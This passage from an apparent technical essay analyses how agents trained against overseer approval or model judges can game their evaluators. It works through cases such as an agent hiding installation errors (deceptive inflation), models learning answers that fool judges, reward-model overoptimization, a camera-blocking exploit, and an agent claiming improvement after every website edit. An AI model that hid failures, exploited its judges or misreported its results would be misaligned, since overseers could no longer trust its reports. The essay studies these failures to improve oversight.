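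One of their examples involves an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 1, failure with a visible error is worth −1, and failure with a hidden error is worth −2 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. With ordinary logging, the expected return is 0. If the agent suppresses errors and the installation fails, the log is empty. The evaluator then has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or skipped the installation, which is worth 0. If $h$ is the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure, suppressing errors appears to be worth

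$$0.5\times1+0.5\times(-2h)=0.5-h.$$

Training favours suppression whenever $h$ is below 0.5, although the true value of suppressing errors is −0.5.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent earns a higher apparent return by making the evaluator overestimate its work more than they otherwise would. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimates at the expense of the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove in Theorem 4.5 that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, an agent that is optimal for the apparent return but not for the true one must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly optimal agent.

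In the installation example, an outcome-blind overseer has the advantage of judging the command before it runs, so they can see that it suppresses error messages and don't have to interpret an empty log. Showing the overseer the immediate result, as Shah recommends for agents that use computers, removes some of this advantage if the overseer pays more attention to the empty log than to the command. Overjustification is a danger in either case, because an agent can waste effort on explanations that win approval.

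Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. In four simulated cases where ordinary training produced suboptimal behaviour, Lang and colleagues used a learning method that accounted for the evaluator's exact beliefs. It found the best action in three cases, one of them by luck. In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. A foresight model that imitates the evaluator doesn't make this correction, because its training target includes the evaluator's mistaken beliefs.

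### Training against language-model judges

Recent experiments with language-model judges show how much an agent can raise a judge's approval without improving its work. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model to answer school mathematics problems and used the same model to judge the answers. The judge never saw the correct answers, so it was much like an outcome-blind overseer. It gave each answer a single verdict, so optimizing one step at a time offered no protection.

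Zhou kept accuracy low by having the model answer without extended reasoning. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, no more than before. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which was about 80% here, and it reached 74 percentage points. In a setting where the model was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. This is a problem for difficult research tasks, where most proposals may be wrong and developers most need a reliable judge.

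The answers themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou kept the original judge frozen, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%, and from 44% to 93% with a model twice the size. Training on correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts caused no such increase. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a model from another family, acceptance rose in only three of five runs.

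Adding judges helped little. Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree, and they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used the three judges' agreement as the training reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The judges shared a tendency to accept plausible answers, and the model learned to give answers that exploited it.

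The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's. A version of this check, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, also worked as a training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

If a judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. This protection depends on the judge being able to do the task. On programming problems, committing to its own answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

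An overseer could do something similar by writing down a preferred next step before reading the agent's proposal. But two good research plans rarely match exactly, and accepting only steps that fit the overseer's own plan is the most restrictive method on Farquhar and colleagues' list. The overseer would be harder to mislead but would reject more good ideas.

A model can also learn excessive caution from its judge. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when judges share a doubt, a model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and combining the judges into a jury doesn't correct this.

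An agent can exploit a weakness in a judge only after coming across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes training runs in which a model judge supplied the only reward. As a check, the researchers built a judge that accepted every answer written without the usual box around it. One model began exploiting this at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Another model, which the researchers hadn't seeded with the pattern, produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never adopted the exploit.

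### Whether a frozen model is easier to mislead than a person

A frozen foresight model is probably easier to mislead in a single step than the live overseer, but harder to mislead gradually. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

The model's main weakness is that the agent can try so many actions on it. If one explanation in a thousand would deceive the model and the person alike, an agent that makes 76,800 attempts will find about 77 that work. A person who rates 500 proposals will probably see none. Even without seeing outcomes, a person may also become suspicious when the same unusual argument keeps appearing, whereas a frozen model will keep rating it the same way.

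An agent can't befriend a frozen model of the overseer, wear it down or build up a reputation with it. An overseer who has approved fifty sensible proposals may read the next one less carefully, but the frozen model will apply the same standard to it as to the first, as long as its input doesn't include the agent's past successes. Retraining the model on the overseer's new ratings would pass on the overseer's suspicions, but also any undeserved trust.

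A model judge can agree with people on ordinary cases and still have such weaknesses. Liang and colleagues compared their model judge with the majority view of 30 people in each of 10 shopping scenarios, and the two agreed every time. With only 10 scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The scenarios also weren't chosen to deceive the judge, as an agent's later proposals might be.

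Tricks that work on a model can work on people too. The shopping assistant learned from a model's immediate preferences, and people then gave it good immediate ratings but made poor purchases. Asking a person to re-rate the agent's highest-scoring proposals would catch errors that only the model makes, but could miss persuasion that also works on people.

A better test would use two groups of people with access to the same documents as the agent. One group would read each proposed action with the agent's explanation, and the other would read only the action. If training keeps widening the gap between their ratings, the explanations may be getting more persuasive or more informative, so the first group should also check the factual claims in them. Developers can do this before anyone carries out the action.

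## Whether predictions drift without outcomes

If an agent's explanations keep getting more persuasive, the error in its scores grows as training continues. This growing error is drift, and developers have to keep checking for it, whereas they can measure a constant bias once and allow for it. For example, an overseer who overrates every large reorganization of a program by 0.10 will probably do the same next year. But a foresight model that was wrong by 0.02 in January and by 0.10 in June could be wrong by far more in December.

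Let $f_t$ be the model's score for an action at time $t$, $p_t$ the prediction the overseer would make at that time, and $v_t$ the action's true value. The total error is the sum of two gaps:

$$f_t-v_t=(f_t-p_t)+(p_t-v_t)$$

The gap between model and overseer can grow because the agent reaches states that the frozen model never saw, or because the developer retrains the model on its own scores. With a frozen model, this gap also grows when the overseer learns something new, even though the overseer has improved. The gap between overseer and truth grows when the agent or the world changes and the overseer's expectations don't keep up. Developers can measure the gap between model and overseer by asking the overseer for new predictions, but they need outcomes to measure the gap between overseer and truth.

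### States the frozen model never saw

Reward models for chatbots predict which of two answers a person will prefer, so they face the same problem as a foresight model that imitates an overseer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the person with a large "gold" model. They used it to compare about 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller models to imitate its choices. They then optimized a language model against each frozen imitator and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model served as the overseer, and the experiment used no outcomes.

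As optimization went on, the imitator's scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose, peaked and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized language model and the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the data. By this formula, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and is back where it started at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. Training about 2.7 times as far as the peak therefore loses the whole gain, while a developer who watches only the imitator sees steady progress.

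Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the imitator's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the imitator would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Collecting more labels before training doesn't fully solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited labels for the original model's answers, a reward model can be wrong about answers the model gives later in training. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly must make some errors, and errors on answers that are rare at the start add little to its training loss, even though those answers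 may become common later.

Their remedy is to refit the reward model with different weights on the old labels. If the agent now chooses an action 30% of the time and used to choose it 1% of the time, each old rating of that action counts 30 times as much. This reweighting improved the final language models in summarization and chatbot tasks. It needs no outcomes, so it would suit an outcome-blind model. But a few ratings with very large weights make the fit noisy, and if the overseer never rated an action, there are no ratings to reweight.

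New labels deal with the problem more directly. Suppose developers divide the optimization into $k$ equal stretches and train a new imitator before each one. Gao and colleagues add up the gains:

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k$$

The last term is the benefit of the new labels. Going from one round to ten adds $2.3\,\beta d$, and going from ten to a hundred adds the same amount again. These figures are calculated from the fitted formula, and the study did not test them. The calculation also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so new labels don't recover whatever the agent loses by optimizing for random noise in the scores.

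The number of labels limits how far an agent can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the divergence from the original model, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the chance that any given answer suits the current prompt. Labels therefore have to multiply for the safe divergence to rise by a fixed amount. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

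Aouad and colleagues tested that range of comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and a curve of this shape explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest imitators almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training one, so an agent that changes during training could behave differently.

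A frozen judge can stay accurate for a while. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using a frozen judge's probabilities as the reward. The gap between the judge's scores and the truth stayed stable over 100 training steps. The model's test accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the answer key supplied the reward. But when they trained the model only on problems it mostly failed, the judge overestimated the model's answers, giving them an average probability of 0.28 when 17% were right.

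The judge also depended partly on outcomes, because Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated it on 1,024 answers marked right or wrong. They work for the company that built the judge, and 100 steps is a short run. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that frozen scores always go wrong quickly. In this experiment, changing the kind of problem did more damage than continuing to train on the same kind.

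### Overseers whose expectations go out of date

New predictions help only if the overseer's judgment is still good. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that experience produces real skill only when the environment contains reliable cues and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care, for example, can learn to recognize infections in newborns before the blood tests come back. By contrast, experts in a long study of political forecasting did no better than newspaper readers at long-range prediction.

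Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, but even they predict temperature and rain better than hail. Physicians are expert at some of their tasks and not others, and a physician who sends a patient home may never hear whether the diagnosis was right. Kahneman and Klein argue that people who get clear feedback tend to know the limits of their expertise, whereas delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback encourages overconfidence. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so developers can't rely on overseers to notice when their own predictions are inaccurate.

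This research is much more about how people acquire skill than whether they lose it once feedback stops. An experienced programmer who no longer sees how projects turn out can still recognize bad code. In a stable environment, an overseer who stops seeing outcomes would probably keep roughly the same bias. The overseer's predictions are more likely to drift when the environment changes.

The agent's own improvement is one such change. An overseer who predicts what an action will achieve must assume how well the agent will carry out the later steps. If the agent completes each step 90% of the time, a plan with ten more steps has a 35% chance of working. If training raises the rate to 98%, the chance becomes 82%. An overseer who still assumes the 90% rate will prefer a safe plan with a 60% chance, and a foresight model that imitates this overseer faithfully will also favor the safe plan, even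 though the longer one is now more likely to work.

Forecasts of AI progress have gone out of date in this way. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, so the forecast's shortfall grew from 8 points to 62 in nine months.

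Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress more than AI experts did, so their skill in geopolitics didn't fully carry over to AI.

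Todd gave too little weight to a recent acceleration and misjudged how benchmark scores rise, but corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, when new results had shown which trend was right. Todd says the forecasts improved after that. This is one person's account of their own record, but it fits the view that forecasters need outcomes when the world changes faster than they expect.

However, seeing results doesn't always correct a belief. In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI tools on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, a difference of 39 percentage points (Dubach, 2026). They had done the work themselves, but they couldn't see how long the same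 tasks would have taken without AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning participants and 4% less for newcomers, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real saving is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If the 18% estimate is right, an unchanged belief that AI saves returning participants 20% would now be off by only 2 percentage points. A fixed belief can become more or less accurate as conditions change, and nobody can tell which has happened by asking the person who holds it.

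Developers could replace a human overseer with an AI forecaster that reads current information. Such systems have improved quickly. In the summer 2026 tournament, professional forecasters beat a team of ten AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. But most tournament questions are about what will happen, whereas an overseer has to predict what will follow if the agent takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

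Some methods reduce an overseer's overconfidence without outcomes. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and spends two minutes writing down why. This can bring out doubts that people would otherwise keep to themselves, but it is less likely to reveal a change in the world that nobody on the team knows about.

### Models trained on their own scores

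Overseer predictions are expensive, so a developer may let the foresight model rate the agent's new actions and then retrain the model on its own ratings. If each round adds 0.02 to the model's error relative to the overseer, ten rounds add 0.20.

Now suppose that new overseer predictions supply a share $w$ of the weight in the training labels. The model's own ratings carry the old error plus 0.02, while the overseer's predictions carry none, so the error after the next round is

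$$e_{t+1}=(1-w)(e_t+0.02).$$

With $w=0.2$, the error settles where $e=0.8(e+0.02)$, which gives $e=0.08$.

| Weight on new overseer predictions | Error after ten rounds | Level at which the error settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | Never settles |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Even a small share of new predictions stops the error from growing without limit, but the level it settles at may still be too high. In Camera Dropbox, the overseer's ratings of the two first moves differ by 0.02. If the error favours the camera, giving the overseer's predictions a weight of 20% still lets the exploit overtake the intended route in the second round. Preventing this would take a weight of more than half. An error that raises all scores equally would do no harm.

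Errors might also compound. If each round enlarges the existing error by 30% before adding 0.02, a weight of 20% no longer limits the error, which keeps growing because $0.8\times1.3=1.04$ is greater than 1. The weight would have to exceed about 23%. These figures are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones by comparing the model with the overseer after each round.

Several studies reviewed in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) suggest that such errors are common when models grade their own work. Huang and colleagues found that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback didn't improve and sometimes got worse. In a study by Pan and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised essays to score higher with a model judge, and the scores rose while the quality stagnated or fell. Panickssery and colleagues found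 that models better at recognizing their own writing also preferred it more strongly. Advani found that agents sometimes declared success after failing, and that no combination of five judges and five prompts caught this reliably.

Park and Choi then ran a small experiment of their own. An agent repeatedly edited a website to increase the number of visitors who signed up. A simulator that the agent could not access measured sign-ups after each edit. The researchers compared three rules for deciding whether to keep an edit. One relied on the agent's own claim, another on a stronger model that read the files and the changes, and the third on measured sign-ups. They tested each rule in three runs of six edits, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

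| Rule for keeping an edit | Kept when there was no gain or a loss | Kept when there was a gain | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement after all 54 website edits, but 56% of the edits either made no difference or made results worse. In one run that relied on these claims, the first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three followed standard website advice by adding customer quotes and another form field. Sign-ups fell to 91, but the agent recorded all six edits as improvements.

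This fits a common pattern in which an overseer's general knowledge is enough to recognize the early, obvious improvements, but later choices depend on details that only results reveal. The stronger model could read every file, but couldn't tell how much a longer page would put visitors off. When Park and Choi gave the model a task with a written specification it could check directly, it made no mistakes of this kind.

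The experiment is only an analogy for retraining, because the agent's and the judge's weights never changed. The final figures are also rough, since each rule had only three runs. Sign-ups could not fall under the third rule, because it kept only edits that raised them. The errors of the other two rules are more useful evidence, because the design did not determine how often the stronger model would be wrong.

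### When outcomes cause the drift

Training on outcomes doesn't prevent drift if the measure of success is flawed. In one of Park and Choi's runs, the agent removed the email confirmation step. Measured sign-ups rose by 7, so a rule based on sign-ups would keep the change. The stronger model rejected it because it would only add unverified accounts, and a real company might well agree.

In Camera Dropbox, suppose again that a share $q$ of the episodes that open towards the camera end in the exploit. When the exploit succeeds, the opening move is worth 1.76 by the measured reward but −0.24 by the reward the designers intended. A model fitted to measured returns therefore overrates the move by

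$$\big[1.76-(-0.24)\big]\,q=2q.$$

Once 10% of those episodes contain the exploit, the score is wrong by 0.20, the same error as after ten rounds of self-training in the earlier example. The agent then takes the exploit more often, which raises $q$ and pushes the error towards 2. The outcome-blind score of 0.89 is also too high, by $1.13q$, but it gives the agent no reason to raise $q$.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from outcomes. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease, so each new case seemed to confirm his skill. An agent that can influence how developers measure its success puts them in a similar position, because each result it produces seems to support the score that encouraged that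 result.

More outcome data therefore strengthens an agent's drift towards an exploit it has found, while more overseer predictions weaken its drift into states that the model scores inaccurately. This gives outcome-blind training an advantage wherever the agent can tamper with the measure. The advantage is much smaller for tasks such as mathematics problems with known answers, where the measure captures nearly everything the designers want and the agent can't change it.

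### What new predictions can correct

A developer can separate several causes of drift without seeing how any episode ended. The overseer rates a random sample of the agent's current actions, and the developer compares these ratings with the model's scores. The overseer also rates some old actions again, without seeing the earlier ratings, so the developer can check whether the overseer's views have changed. If the developer has been retraining the model, they can score the same actions with a saved copy of the original to see how much the retraining has changed the scores.

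Suppose the current model scores the agent's new actions 0.12 higher than the overseer does, while the original copy scores them 0.05 higher. Retraining accounts for the 0.07 difference. If the overseer now rates the old actions 0.04 lower than before, and has become stricter about new actions by the same amount, that change accounts for about 0.04 of the remaining 0.05. The other 0.01 or so comes from unfamiliar states.

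These comparisons take the overseer's time, so developers also need warning signs that are easier to monitor to decide when to make them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among judges, and cases with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks. Developers can track the first two without outcomes, and also the third if the independent check is another overseer.

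| Cause of drift | Effect of new overseer predictions | What outcomes add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches states the model never saw | They correct the scores if the overseer rates those states | Whether the overseer judges the new states well |
| The overseer changes their mind | They bring the model up to date | Whether the new view is better than the old one |
| The model learns from its own scores | They limit the error, or remove it if they replace the model's own labels | Whether the overseer's labels are accurate |
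| The world or the agent changes, but the overseer's expectations don't | They repeat the outdated expectations | Evidence that the expectations are wrong |

The last case can escape every comparison between model and overseer. Suppose self-training adds 0.02 to the model's scores in each round, as before, and the overseer's own optimism also grows by 0.02 a round. With 20% of the weight on new predictions, the model's error relative to the truth follows

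$$E_{t+1}=0.8\,(E_t+0.02)+0.2\times0.02\,(t+1),$$

which gives $E_t=0.02t$, exactly the overseer's own error. After ten rounds, both are wrong by 0.20, and the developer's checks show perfect agreement.

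## Using outcomes in small or restricted amounts

When an overseer and a foresight model drift into the same error, developers can detect it only from outcomes. They may therefore want to use some outcome information without rewarding exploits. For example, they can show the overseer the next screen or simulate the results of advice. They can also limit how far ahead real rewards count, how outcomes may change the scores, or who sees the results.

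Every scheme raises the question of whether an exploit that the overseer didn't foresee can gain reward relative to an honest action. The comparison has to be relative because a short-sighted agent takes whichever action scores highest. Lowering an honest action's score by 0.1 therefore favors the exploit as much as raising the exploit's score by 0.1.

### Real rewards for the next few steps

Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent optimizes real rewards for $M$ steps and relies on approval for everything after that. With the indices shifted so that $M=1$ gives the MONA objective, their formula is

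$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{t+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)+r^A(s_{t+M-1},a_{t+M-1})\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The main benefit is that errors in approval matter less often. If approval can be wrong by $e$, a one-step agent can lose up to $2e$ at every step. An agent that plans in blocks of $M$ steps, with approval only at the end of each block, can lose up to $2e$ per block. On the ten-step route in Camera Dropbox, with errors of up to 0.01, the worst possible loss falls from 0.20 to 0.04 when $M$ is 5.

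An agent can benefit from an exploit the overseer doesn't foresee if the reward arrives within the $M$ steps. In one starting position, the intended route needs 10 steps and the exploit needs 25. When $M = 24$, the exploit returns at most 0.76, because only one box goes in during those steps and the overseer predicts no further reward. The intended route returns 0.90, so the agent takes it. When $M = 25$, the exploit returns 1.75, so the agent blocks the camera.

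Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon $M$ from 1 to the full 50 steps and added normally distributed noise to the approval. Noisier approval required a longer horizon, but the exploit returned when the horizon was too long. Because the episodes started from random positions, the exploit became more common gradually as $M$ increased instead of appearing at a single value.

Noise clearly affects the first move, where approval for the two routes differs by only 0.02. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a one-step agent picks the right route 92% of the time. At a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels in the experiment, it does so 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Looking further ahead helps because the reward for pushing a box into the hole has no noise.

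Very noisy approval can be worse than no approval. Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle, but they avoided the exploit better than agents with very noisy approval. The overall pattern stayed the same in a larger grid, where both the intended route and the exploit were longer.

Developers have to be careful where they add the approval. The formula includes it once, at the end. Taken literally, the description of the Camera Dropbox algorithm includes it at every step, because it adds approval to the reward and then runs $M$ passes. When a box is next to the hole, the remaining value is about 0.99. An agent looking five steps ahead could then wait four steps before pushing and collect more than 4.5 in total, compared with 0.99 for pushing immediately.

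A longer horizon doesn't always increase the return. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on the first path and −1, 10 and −100 on the second. The one-step agent compares only the first rewards, 1 and −1, and takes the first path. The two-step agent compares the sums of the first two rewards, −9 and 9, and takes the second.

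Rewards beyond the horizon can also influence the agent indirectly. The reward an agent expects four steps from now depends on how it will behave then, and training shapes that behaviour using rewards that come even later. Farquhar and colleagues think the result is hard to predict but probably safer than optimizing the whole episode. Their evidence for the compromise comes from a small puzzle in which they knew the exploit and could see which values of $M$ were safe.

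### One curve for every score

Developers can instead use outcomes to correct the scale of the scores. They record the results of a sample of actions, then fit a curve that converts each score into the average result of actions with that score. If the curve always rises, the correction doesn't change how actions rank by approval.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses this method to evaluate language models. It fits the curve to trusted labels for 5% to 25% of the data, using isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error. The curve may have flat stretches, which matter for exploits.

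In Camera Dropbox, suppose that half of the episodes that open towards the camera end in the exploit. The average result after that move is then 1.325, compared with 0.91 after the first move of the intended route. The overseer scores the two moves 0.89 and 0.91 respectively, so a rising curve can't fit both averages, because the move with the lower score has the higher result. With equal numbers of episodes starting with each move and no other data, isotonic regression gives both moves the combined average, about 1.12. This ties the two moves, so the agent may take either.

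A straight line has no flat stretches, but an ordinary fit to the same data would slope downwards and reverse the ranking, so developers have to require a positive slope. A line has only two adjustable numbers, so it transmits very little outcome information but also fits the data less well. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, points out that a linear correction cannot remove a curved bias, however much labelled data is available. Morandi also treats recovering the average score and getting individual scores right as separate problems, and a correction can succeed at one and fail at the other.

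Even a strictly rising curve can help an exploit when the agent also receives an immediate reward. For example, an honest action with approval of 0.60 and no immediate reward initially beats a set-up action with approval of 0.50 and an immediate reward of 0.05, by 0.60 to 0.55. If actions scored at 0.60 succeed 60% of the time, the correction leaves the honest action's total at 0.60. But if 14% of the actions scored at 0.50 are set-ups for exploits that always succeed, and the rest succeed half the time, the average result at 0.50 is 0.57. The correction then raises the set-up action's total to 0.62, so it beats the honest action.

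Applying the curve to the whole score, including the immediate reward, would prevent this. But then a strictly rising curve would never change which action a one-step agent prefers, so it couldn't improve the agent's choices either. The correction helps only where it can change how much approval counts against something else, such as an immediate reward or a fixed threshold for asking for help. For example, it could fix the underconfidence that comes from averaging overseers with different evidence. That underconfidence can lead an agent to prefer a small immediate reward to a much better plan.

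Some methods fit different corrections to different kinds of action. Landesberg and Narayan recommend including features such as answer length in the correction, because language-model judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. This improved their rankings of language models. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge's confidence across many groups at once. Its method can change which of two answers the judge prefers, and it improved calibration and predictive performance on five sets of comparisons.

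With outcomes as labels, the same flexibility would reward exploits. Suppose actions affecting a sensor tend to produce better measured results than the overseer predicted. A correction for that group would raise their scores and could put them above honest actions, even if nobody had identified the group beforehand. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that its method limits the bias even in unnamed groups, provided the pattern of errors shows up in the numerical representation of the text.

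However, the labels in that work are human preferences. A developer could use the overseer's own careful judgments as labels to correct a foresight model group by group, without using any outcomes.

Heath also calibrated approval models on outcomes in Camera Dropbox, but that experiment doesn't test a single rising curve because approval there was the difference between two classifiers' estimates. Calibrating each classifier with its own rising curve can change the order of those differences.

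### Corrections that only lower scores

A developer might hope to make outcomes safe by allowing them only to lower scores. The corrected score is then the smaller of the prediction $p$ and the result $G$:

$$f=\min(p,G)$$

An exploit can never score higher than the overseer predicted, however good its outcome, but it can still gain an advantage when the scores of other actions are lowered. Suppose the overseer predicts 0.6 for both an honest action and an exploit. The honest action achieves 0.4 and the exploit 1.0. Their corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent now prefers the exploit, although their original scores were equal.

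The overseer doesn't even have to be wrong about the honest action. If it has a 60% chance of success and the overseer correctly predicts 0.6, its corrected score is 0.6 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, for an average of

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0=0.36.$$

A perfectly calibrated prediction loses $p(1-p)$ on average from the correction, so an exploit that guarantees a good measurement loses nothing. The rule therefore favours actions with reliable results, and tampering with the measurement is a very effective way to make results reliable.

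Averaging the results of many similar actions before comparing them with the prediction removes this penalty for bad luck. Averaging doesn't help when the overseer has overestimated the honest action. The rule gives some protection when the overseer already rates the exploit low, since an action predicted at 0.1 can't score above 0.1. In Camera Dropbox, where the scores differ by only 0.02, three wasted steps on the intended route would be enough to make it score lower than the exploit. These points follow from the rule's arithmetic, and it would take an experiment to show how often honest actions score lower than exploits in practice.

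### Keeping outcomes for evaluation

Developers need to know whether a finished agent works, and measuring its results does no harm if nothing in training depends on them. But people usually act on evaluations. If a developer trains 16 agents and keeps the one with the highest measured return, that choice can convey up to $\log_2 16=4$ bits of information about outcomes.

Suppose that 5% of training runs produce an agent that uses the exploit, perhaps because of an accident or a mistake in the foresight model. The chance that at least one of the 16 does so is

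$$1-0.95^{16}\approx0.56.$$

The exploit earns the highest return, so the developer has a 56% chance of choosing an agent that uses it. Selection has made the exploit about 11 times as likely, even though no agent ever received an outcome as a reward.

Four bits are too few to specify a long exploit from scratch. A sequence of 25 moves with four possible directions at each takes 50 bits, so a single selection mostly amplifies exploits that already exist. Repeated selection is more dangerous because a developer who starts each round from the previous winner can pass on up to 40 bits in ten rounds. Changing the prompts or training settings after every evaluation has a similar effect.

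The MONA experiments include a small example. When Farquhar and colleagues showed that an agent could unlearn the exploit, they plotted the run with the highest observed reward out of three, a choice that can convey up to 1.6 bits. This selection makes the finding more convincing because the exploit raises observed reward, so the highest-scoring run would have tended to be one that kept using it. They also report that all three runs looked similar.

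The quality of the measurement can matter more than the number of bits. In the test-driven development task, writing trivial tests doesn't help an agent pass the researchers' held-back tests, so selecting agents by their results on those tests wouldn't favour the exploit, whereas selecting by the share of self-written tests passed would. When developers have no trustworthy measure, they can choose the agent using the overseer's judgments and look at the measured return only afterwards. If they then choose again, the outcomes have influenced the choice.

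### Measuring the average error

A random sample of outcomes can show how far the scores are off on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine such a sample with a much larger number of predictions. With $N$ predictions for actions whose results nobody has checked, and $n$ actions with known results $Y_i$, the estimate of the average result is

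$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big).$$

The second term is the average error in the sample. If 10,000 plans have an average score of 0.80, and a random 100 of them also average 0.80 but succeed only 60% of the time, the estimate is $0.80-0.20=0.60$. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

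where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the scores.

The predictions help most when they separate successes from failures. Consider again the overseer who predicts 0.8 for half of the plans and 0.4 for the other half, when the true success rates are 0.9 and 0.3. With 100 outcomes and 10,000 predictions, the interval is ±0.078, compared with ±0.096 from the outcomes alone. With the same predictions and only about 60 outcomes, it would be ±0.10, which is narrow enough to detect an error of 0.20 shared by the model and the overseer. Comparing the model with the overseer would miss that error.

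The same overseer scores the better plans 0.1 too low and the worse ones 0.1 too high, so its average error is zero. To find errors that cancel out like this, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average error separately in ten bands of scores.

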